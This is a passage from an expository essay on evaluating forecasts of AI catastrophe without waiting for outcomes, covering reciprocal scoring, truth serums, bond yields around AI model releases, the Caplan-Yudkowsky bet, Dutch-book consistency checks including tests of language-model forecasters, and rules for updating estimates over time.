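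Karger and colleagues reply that an organiser should recruit people whose records show little bias. In their mathematical model, they go further and assume that each person's information is correct on average, so that errors cancel out in the median. But on AI catastrophe, the sceptics and the worried group each think the other group's members share a bias, so the choice of panel would largely decide the result.

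Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they alone know. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. But one person's discovery moves the team's median only if that person persuades many of the others. An unusual argument about AI might spread much less easily than a fact about a virus.

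Karger and colleagues suggest making people contribute to group discussions and giving prizes for the best written reasons to prevent laziness. They also suggest keeping team membership secret or using more than two teams to stop friends on different teams from coordinating their answers. After the COVID-19 trial, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated the difference at only 15% on average.

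Secrecy can't help once an organiser publishes the results. Anyone can look up the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for human extinction from AI, so a person paid to predict a similar panel's median could repeat them. The next panel's median would then partly reflect the last one's. In the COVID-19 trial, forecasters worked alone for four days before they could see their own team's forecasts. That delays copying within a team, but it doesn't stop forecasters from copying published figures.

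The 2022 tournament also used reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that, among both experts and superforecasters, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because the same pattern could appear even if the higher ones were right. People tend to assume that others think roughly as they do. Suppose the median estimate is 3%. Someone who believes 30% and guesses that others are half as worried will predict 15% and miss by 12 points. Someone who believes 0.1% can't miss by more than three points by guessing too low, because the median is only three points above zero.

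### Truth serums, proxies and self-resolving markets

In the Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, people give their own answer and predict the share of respondents who will give each answer. Answers score higher when they are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say that the risk from AI is above 10%, but the average prediction was that 20% would say so. That answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The opposite answer, which 70% gave and 80% were predicted to give, scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

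The method encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so each person expects their true opinion to be more common than the group will predict. According to Karger and colleagues, researchers who tried the method in online surveys got more honest answers, though a group's honest answers can still be wrong.

Proxy scoring keeps an ordinary scoring rule and replaces the unknown outcome with a number available now, such as an average of other people's forecasts. If the true probability is *p*, the forecast is *q* and the proxy is *r*, the expected squared error is

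E(*q* − *r*)² = (*q* − *p*)² + Var(*r*),

provided that *r* equals *p* on average. Random error in the proxy adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the best forecast is still *p*. If the proxy is too high by an amount *b* on average, however, the best forecast becomes *p* + *b*. An organiser who used the worried group's median as the proxy would reward people for saying 20%, and one who used the sceptics' median would reward them for saying 0.12%.

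In a self-resolving market, traders state their probabilities one after another, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each statement. The organiser treats the last probability as the outcome and pays earlier traders for moving the market towards it. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Because the final trader has seen everyone else's forecasts, earlier traders can expect the last probability to reflect good information, but it can just as easily reflect an error that many traders share.

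### A share of votes reported as a probability

An organiser can also have a panel judge later what happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's monthly survey, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In its 2025 report, the institute first described this as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to that scenario. After critics objected, it changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose it.

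titotal, who explained the mistake after a forum user called Yarrow Bouchard had noticed it, separates three questions. One asks for the chance that progress will be rapid. Another asks for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The question in the survey asks what share of the panel will choose it.

The same beliefs can give different probabilities for rapid progress and for the panel choosing "rapid", and a different forecast again for the share of panelists who choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. For the share of votes, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it weren't. The expected number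 is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. The panel scores these answers by squared error, so 37% is the best answer for an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely.

Working backwards from the published 23% shows how little it reveals without knowing what the experts thought of the panel.

| Expected behaviour of the panel | Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Belief that gives an answer of 23% |
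|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges correctly | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Half the panel fails to recognise rapid progress | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| The panel in titotal's example | 86% | 23% | Less than 1% |

These calculations also assume that people answered the question as written. The question came with three and a half pages of text, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Others probably misread it too, since the institute itself described the question in two incorrect ways.

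Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the format because organisers can count votes and score the forecasts even if experts still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He gave the example of Bob, a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but whose prediction of his colleagues' votes may still be useful. titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored but doubts that one question can separate Bob's view of progress from his prediction of the votes. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely will answer 50%, and so will one who thinks the panellists will vote at random. titotal therefore recommends also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress.

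Karger also pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings had other support. titotal agrees that the mistake doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. But the mistake affected the question that came closest to asking whether AI will soon transform the world, and people are likely to quote that figure on its own.

The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's objections. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. People who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose, and starting from such an ambitious description may have made faster progress seem more likely.

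### What interest rates would show

Bond investors have money at stake, which survey respondents usually don't. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation, and it depends partly on how much people want to save. In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect transformative AI soon should save less, whether they think it will go well or badly. People have little need to save for twenty years from now if they expect to be far richer by then, and no need if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

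The argument follows from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule, which they set out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023):

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending between periods. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well by growth of 30% a year, which gives a rate of 31%. A yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as greater impatience, so it also raises the rate.

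Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were greatly underestimating it.

Evidence from ordinary conditions supports the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues acknowledge several exceptions to the theory. If AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer on average, people may save more as a precaution. If it constantly creates new things worth buying, people may still value extra money highly after they become rich. And if people care only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less.

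The figure of 31% also assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Bond pricing shows the effect of a smaller probability. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that extinction ("doom") and a world without scarcity ("bliss") have the same effect on bond prices, because money is useless after either. If *p* is the chance that one of them happens before a bond matures in *h* years, and nothing else changes, the bond loses a fraction *p* of its value. Its yield, the yearly return to someone who buys it now, rises by about −log(1 − *p*)/*h*.

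| Chance of doom or bliss within 30 years | Rise in the yield of a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.004 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

The worried group's 20% covers the whole period to 2100. Spread evenly over those 74 years, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to interest rates, and central banks often change their rates by nearly that much at a single meeting. Low long-term rates are therefore evidence against the view that AI will almost certainly transform or end the world within 30 years, but they can't show whether 20% or 0.12% is the better estimate for 2100.

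### Bond yields around new AI models

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi examined how yields on US government bonds changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If investors saw a new model as a sign that transformative AI was closer, the theory implied that yields should rise. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after it.

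*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (July 2026) extended the earlier study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It also used a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases, which suggested that those models were better than expected, and to a later date around the time of the other 13.

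Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 random sets of dates to check whether the falls could be due to chance. The *p*-values in the table allow for the number of bonds they tested.

| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 that brought the Metaculus date closer | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 that pushed it back | 0.976 | 0.744 |

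So yields fell mainly when the news suggested faster progress, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. The result didn't depend on any single release, though in some cases removing two or three made it statistically insignificant. A stricter test that allowed for releases influencing one another gave weaker results, with a *p*-value of 0.120 for the 17 releases over the longer period.

One reading is that investors came to expect less growth, or a lower chance of doom or bliss. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. If the second effect accumulated over all 30 releases, the yearly chance would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93% in 2022, or about 26% over a decade. Few investors can have believed that before most of them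 had heard of ChatGPT. Andrews and Farboodi also find these figures surprisingly large and their model's assumptions unrealistic, so they consider other explanations.

AI could make the economy grow while making many workers poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, people who rely on wages and can't invest in risky assets save desperately to protect themselves. Blockworks reports that the interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. In an earlier model of his, transformative AI pushed rates up to 16% because people competed to own wealth before it arrived. Maresca says the two models mark the limits of what is theoretically possible. With limits that far apart, almost any interest rate is consistent with the arrival of transformative AI.

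Another explanation is that falling yields are a sign of optimism about AI. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would make government debt safer by raising tax revenue much more than public spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced this in. Insurance against a US government default should get cheaper if the debt becomes safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price around the releases.

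Other evidence makes the pattern harder to interpret. Daniel Björkegren finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Company spending also seems to contradict the pessimistic reading of bond yields. The five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about twice that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. They infer from the spending and industry forecasts that the firms expect high economic growth, though with great uncertainty.

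Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show which explanation is right. The yields therefore don't provide a probability to compare with a forecast. Even if they did, that probability would combine doom and bliss.

### A bet that pays the pessimist first

Two people can bet on whether AI will cause human extinction, separately from whether it will make life much better. Someone who correctly predicts extinction can't collect the winnings afterward, so the optimist has to pay in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030.

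If money earned no interest, the bet would be fair to someone who thought the chance of extinction was 50%. That person would gain $100 for certain and expect to pay back half of $200. But Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years. If *i* is the yearly real return he could earn on it, or the rate at which he could otherwise borrow, he breaks even when

100 × (1 + *i*)<sup>13</sup> = 200 × (1 − *p*),

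where *p* is the chance of extinction by AI before 2030.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At an interest rate of 2%, the bet suggests that Yudkowsky's probability was above 35% and Caplan's was below it. At 5.5%, it suggests nothing about Yudkowsky's beliefs, because a person who would otherwise have to borrow at that rate should take the $100 even if they think AI is harmless. Caplan also had to consider the chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay. With stakes this small, both men may have cared more about publicizing their disagreement than about the money.

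A bet on the same terms could not separate the two groups in the 2023 study. Someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would presumably give a lower chance by 2030, so at a real interest rate of 2%, the typical member of either group should take Caplan's side of the bet.

A bet running to 2100 could separate them in theory. Someone certain that AI is harmless should be willing to borrow $100 at the end of 2026 and repay $433 in 2100, which is 2% annual interest. Someone who thinks extinction has a 20% chance should be willing to promise up to $541, because the debt may never fall due. The sceptic would lend for any repayment above about $434, so the two could agree on a sum in between. But the difference between $434 and $541 over 74 years amounts to only 0.3 percentage points of interest a year. A slight doubt about whether the borrower's heirs would pay could easily outweigh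 it.

### Traders who agree and are wrong

Bond prices and bets reflect only what traders believe, with more weight on those who trade more. Both are often good forecasts because traders lose money when they are wrong. If a company's shares are too cheap, investors who notice can buy them and profit when the earnings arrive.

The same correction would work poorly for extinction. If investors underestimate the danger, someone who knows better can bet on rising interest rates by selling long-term bonds. That person profits only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. If the danger becomes obvious only at the end, or never does, those who foresaw it earn nothing. Investors who ignore the danger lose no money they could have spent afterwards, so they have little financial reason to study it.

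Investors would have more reason to predict a boom correctly, since they would live to enjoy their profits. But they have no experience of growth at 30% a year. The bond data that Chow and colleagues studied went back only a few decades, and none of the countries covered grew nearly that fast. Investors also read the published surveys and forecasts. If they adopt a published estimate and prices move to match it, the match is evidence only that they believed the estimate.

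## Can an estimate be shown wrong by its own inconsistency?

A critic can also test whether a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. This test requires no outcome, panel or market, because incoherent probabilities can't all be right, whatever happens.

The usual argument for coherence comes from Bruno de Finetti. If a person's probability is a fair price for a bet, they should be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. De Finetti proved that if a person's probabilities are incoherent, an opponent can combine bets at those prices so that the person loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book, and none exists if the probabilities are coherent.

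Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, and the chance of a major AI accident by 2040 at 10%. The forecaster would raise the 3% to 12% if the accident happened and leave it at 3% otherwise. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these two conditional estimates should average to the overall 3%, but they come to 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 3%, or 3.9%. An opponent can exploit the gap with four bets, each at a price the forecaster considers fair. The table shows what the forecaster wins or loses.

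| Forecaster's bet | Accident and catastrophe | Accident only | Catastrophe only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells, for $30, a ticket paying $1,000 on catastrophe | −$970 | +$30 | −$970 | +$30 |
| Buys the same ticket for $120, with a refund if there is no accident | +$880 | −$120 | $0 | $0 |
| Buys the same ticket for $30, with a refund if there is an accident | $0 | $0 | +$970 | −$30 |
| Buys, for $9, a ticket paying $90 on the accident | +$81 | +$81 | −$9 | −$9 |
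| Total | −$9 | −$9 | −$9 | −$9 |

The guaranteed loss is $1,000 times the gap of 0.9 percentage points. It is fixed as soon as the forecaster states the four probabilities, so anyone can calculate it without waiting until 2100 to learn whether the catastrophe happens. The forecaster can refuse to bet, but the four prices still can't all be fair.

The loss doesn't show which probability is wrong. The forecaster could raise the overall estimate to 3.9%, lower the estimate for the case without an accident to 2%, or decide that an accident would make no difference and lower the estimate for that case from 12% to 3%. Only the first changes the overall estimate of catastrophe.

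### Checks that need no outcome

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten rules that a set of forecasts should obey. The table includes the rules most useful for AI risk and two others.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 20% for extinction, 90% for survival |
| Exclusive outcomes | Outcomes of which exactly one must happen add up to 100% | 40% for slow AI progress, 50% for moderate, 30% for rapid |
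| Subsets | A narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one that includes it | 3% for extinction, 2% for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity |
| Nested dates | An event can't be likelier by an earlier date than by a later one | 5% by 2050, 4% by 2100 |
| Conditional and overall estimates | The conditional estimates average to the overall one | The example above |
| Rewording | The same event gets the same probability | 2% in one wording, 1% in another |

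These rules apply to probabilities that a person holds at the same time. Someone who says 3% in May and 12% in June may have learned something in between, so revisions over time need a different test.

### Conflicts in published forecasts

The medians from the 2022 tournament pass the simplest consistency checks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a lower chance, 6%, of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI also rises with later dates, from one in a million by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100.

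Estimates can pass a consistency test and still be implausible. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through nuclear war was 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. These figures are consistent, but someone who believed them would think that nuclear war could cause extinction in the first eight years but could not in the next twenty.

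A group's medians can also fail a check that every member's estimates pass. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by AI 10% and extinction by anything else 0%, another gives 0% and 10%, and a third gives 1% to each. Each adds correctly, for totals of 10%, 10% and 2%, but the medians are 1% for AI, 1% for other causes and 10% for the total. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to only 0.46%, less than half their median for extinction from any cause, but this doesn't prove their estimates were incoherent. The subset and date checks are safer, because if everyone in a group ranks two events in the same order, the medians keep that order.

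AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a higher probability to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by losing control of advanced AI than to the same outcome caused by advances in AI in any way. The first event seems to be included in the second. Their median date for machines matching people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116, although jobs consist of tasks. These conflicts show that an individual was inconsistent only if the same person gave both answers, but they do show that the published figure depends heavily on which question a reader quotes.

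Forecasts on Metaculus also seem to conflict, although they are logically coherent. At one time its users gave a 0.3% chance that humans would go extinct before 2100, while a linked series of questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% in the same period. (A version of the second forecast that gave more weight to users with good records implied 3.7%.) Extinction counts as a fall of more than 95%, so it can have the lower probability. But together the figures imply that if such a fall happened, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be only about one in 40, or one in 12 with the weighted version.

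On a third Metaculus question, forecasters estimated the existential risk from AGI for different arrival dates, and their answers ranged from 9.3% to 50%. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive this century, the overall risk must be at least about 9%, which is thirty times the extinction estimate. The forecasters may have believed that most existential catastrophes would leave survivors, or that many would come after 2100, which could explain the gap. More probably, different people answered the different questions, and some of them had little reason to try hard on the extinction question. Users have joked about giving it low probabilities because nobody would be around to score them.

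### The same people at 2% and at one in 30 million

The most striking inconsistency is in the survey of the public described in the first section. In the "1 in X" follow-up, the median for human extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, and the median for human extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The follow-up gave people ten examples of probabilities, from a coin toss to the one-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute.

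A person who held both AI estimates at once would buy a ticket that pays $1,000 in the event of extinction for $20 and sell it for a small fraction of a cent. The answers for different dates also conflict. The public's median for AI extinction by 2030, given as a percentage, was 0.001%. That is 300 times as high as the later answer for the whole period to 2100, which includes the years to 2030.

Within each format, however, the answers were consistent. Extinction caused by AI made up 40% of the total risk when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea how large either risk is in absolute terms.

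The follow-up introduced the odds format and the examples at the same time. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested separating their effects by showing some people the rare events as percentages and others odds for common events, such as rolling a five with a die. The institute did try different examples, as its research director, Ezra Karger, explains in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger says this could mean that they were badly calibrated or just trying to say the risk is very low.

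A percentage can be equally hard to interpret. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of human extinction at perhaps 15%.

By September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected them less, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was one in a million, so they were able to write very small percentages. But the public also gave a very small percentage for 2030, and their estimates for 2100 still changed with the format.

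Another commenter replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much weaker in experts and still matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of a thousand and the experts' 3% by a factor of ten thousand, both medians would be around one in 300,000, which few people would cite as a reason for alarm.

There is some evidence that the answer format affects practised forecasters too. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) notes that experts and experienced forecasters, like laypeople, have often given positive probabilities to nearly impossible events. In its own data, forecasts on an ordinary scale tended to narrow towards a single value, while those on a logarithmic scale stayed wide. The study suggests that the scale was the most likely reason.

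Researchers can test which format works best by asking about rare events whose frequency is known. Karger describes an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not last. Reference values don't always lower estimates. When Karger asked Rodriguez during the interview how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about one in 300,000, she decided that stings were probably a little more common than that, which more than tripled her estimate.

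Avital Morris, describing the institute's research plans, says that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but overestimate their probability when asked about them. The institute wants to test whether top forecasters can estimate tiny probabilities consistently, and whether their estimates are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the answers. The second test matters more, because a way of asking for estimates could make them consistent without making them accurate.

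### Consistency tests of language models

Much of the recent work on consistency uses language models, which can answer thousands of related questions in separate sessions. Comparing models requires a measure of how inconsistent their answers are. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that a Dutch book shows only whether a set of answers is inconsistent, not by how much, because an opponent can multiply the guaranteed profit by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore calculate the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share price would fall by less than one standard deviation, a 38.33% chance that it would rise by less than one, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 78.33%, and an opponent could make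 about 1.1 cents per dollar staked from the difference.

Paleka and colleagues use the gain in log score that an opponent could guarantee by correcting the model's probabilities. If a model gives *p* to an event and *q* to its opposite, the gain is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For answers of 50% and 60%, this is about 0.01, which they chose as the threshold for failing a check. For answers of 89% and 1%, which also add up to ten points away from 100%, it is 0.057. The second pair scores worse because a ten-point error matters more near certainty.

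For very small risks, the threshold is far too lenient. A model that gave extinction 0.9% and survival 99.9999999% would pass, although the second answer implies an extinction risk of one in a billion. The public's two medians for AI extinction differ by a factor of 600,000 but score only about 0.02 by the same formula. The formula is based on how much an opponent could be guaranteed to win by betting against the estimates. That amount is small when the probabilities are small, so the measure will miss large relative errors in the range where many estimates of AI risk fall.

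Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They used questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles, all of which had resolved by autumn 2024. In the table, a positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. The last column shows how often o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed each check on the website questions.

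| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Subsets | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Conditional estimates average to the overall one | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 | – |

The results vary widely between checks. Consistency with the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities predicted accuracy very well, but consistency with the averaging rule, which the forecaster in the worked example broke, barely predicted it. A second measure of inconsistency gave the averaging rule a correlation of 0.77 on the website questions but only 0.06 on the news questions. Better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Scores on a general knowledge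 exam unrelated to forecasting had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks.

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship among 15 newer models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy on next-day share returns. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar, while the Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Coherence therefore separated the models much more clearly than accuracy did. Adding a relevant news headline to the question made the answers less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

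Models did much better in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most had excellent scores for consistency across exclusive outcomes and chains of events that imply one another. This is probably because each model gave probabilities for all the outcomes of an event together, whereas Andrews and Sarkar, like Paleka and colleagues, asked each question separately. It is easier to keep probabilities consistent when giving them together, and this is probably true of people too.

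### Making forecasts consistent

Repairing an inconsistency can always improve forecasts in one sense. *Probability Contracts* (2026) cites a theorem that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better score whatever happens. Suppose the forecaster who gives 20% to extinction and 90% to survival changes these to 15% and 85%. The sum of the two Brier scores falls from 1.45 to 1.445 if humanity dies out, and from 0.05 to 0.045 if it survives. The improvement is small, and it comes from taking the extra 10 percentage points equally from both forecasts, which requires no knowledge of AI.

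In practice, too, consistency alone does little to improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompted a model with related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. This made its forecasts more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but not reliably on others, and didn't reliably make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues tried several methods on forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026).

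| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Inconsistency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | All |
| Ask a language model, without special training, to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | All |
| Average ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | About half |
| Train a second model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | 83% to 90% |

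The two perfectly consistent methods did worse than two that left some contradictions. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the written reasoning from their trained model, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction is useful mainly as a sign that the reasoning should be rechecked.

Training for accuracy can improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions drawn from the news, rewarding it for accurate and well-calibrated answers. The model also became much more consistent on long-range questions from Paleka and colleagues, who had prepared 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts for 2028 so that researchers could compare models before the answers were known. Once those questions resolve, researchers can check whether the more consistent models were also more accurate several years ahead.

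### Coherent sets that contradict each other

A forecaster who knows nothing can still pass every consistency check. For example, answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for complements, rewording and conditional averages. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly coherent person who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%.

Coherence also leaves the overall level of risk almost entirely open. Dividing every probability in a coherent set of AI disaster estimates by a thousand, and adding the difference to the probability of no disaster, produces another coherent set. Extinction is still less likely than catastrophe, estimates for earlier dates are still no higher than those for later ones, and the chance that a given disaster leads to extinction is unchanged. The public's answers fell in roughly this way when the question format changed, but by a factor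 of over half a million. Among superforecasters in the 2022 tournament who gave nonzero answers, the highest estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, yet each forecaster's estimates could have been coherent.

A risk estimate is harder to change when the forecaster connects the disaster to an event that isn't rare. Someone who gives a major AI accident a 10% chance, and says that catastrophe would then be 12% likely, can't consistently put the overall risk below 1.2%. They would have to lower at least one of those two numbers to defend an estimate of 0.12%.

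## How should an estimate change over time, and how do forecasters audit their own?

A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with each other may still revise them badly. The averaging rule for cruxes applies to every kind of revision, so today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. Someone who expects, on average, to be at 15% next year already has reason to be at 15% now.

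Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied the rule to his own and others' habit of growing more worried each time a company released a better model. In his example, someone in 2023 gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a distant prospect, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their present estimate should be 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith suspects that people in this position often say something like 10%, because a model they have never used doesn't feel dangerous, and then jump to 50% when GPT-6 turns out to be as capable as they expected.

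The rule lets people predict the direction of a revision. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, so the expected change is zero. The rule does limit how far and how often an estimate should move, and anyone with a list of someone's past estimates can check that without waiting for 2100.

### How far a small estimate should rise

Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 20%. That possibility alone would contribute 2 percentage points to their present estimate, twice the 1% they gave. To be consistent, they can give at most a 5% chance to ever reaching 20%, and only if their estimate would otherwise fall to zero. If it would otherwise settle at 0.5%, the limit is about 2.6%.

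If a forecaster is consistent, the chance that their estimate will ever grow *k*-fold is at most 1/*k*. The median sceptic in the 2023 study, at 0.12%, should have seen at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching the worried group's 20%. Carlsmith takes a more extreme case from the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. At that level, the chance of ever reaching 1% should be at most one in 50,000. Falls are much less restricted, so a forecaster at 20% can, without inconsistency, see up to an 80% chance of one day dropping to 0.12%.

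Someone whose estimate has risen from 1% to 20% should have given that rise at most a 5% chance when they were at 1%. An opponent who bought tickets on catastrophe at the 1% price and sold them at the 20% price would have multiplied the stake by 20. In Shafer's test by betting, that gain is strong evidence against the forecaster.

Carlsmith's own record is a milder case. He more than doubled his 2021 estimate of 5% soon afterwards, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely. He had also estimated a 65% chance that someone would build the dangerous kind of system, so the 5% implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He realised that, faced with such a system, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He isn't sure whether he received enough bad news to justify the change or had been wrong to begin with, and he thinks the sensible response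 is to say "oops" and correct the number.

The test is also hard to apply to tiny probabilities that people make up on the spot. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give the chance that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then a moment later change it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>. The estimate has grown by a factor of ten billion, but this shows only that the person never had a precise number in mind.

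### Too much movement

A forecaster can pass the first test and still change their mind too often. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure this by adding up the squares of the changes. Let *p* be the present estimate and *p*′ the next one. Because *p*′ must equal *p* on average,

E(*p*′ − *p*)² = E(*p*′²) − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − E[*p*′(1 − *p*′)].

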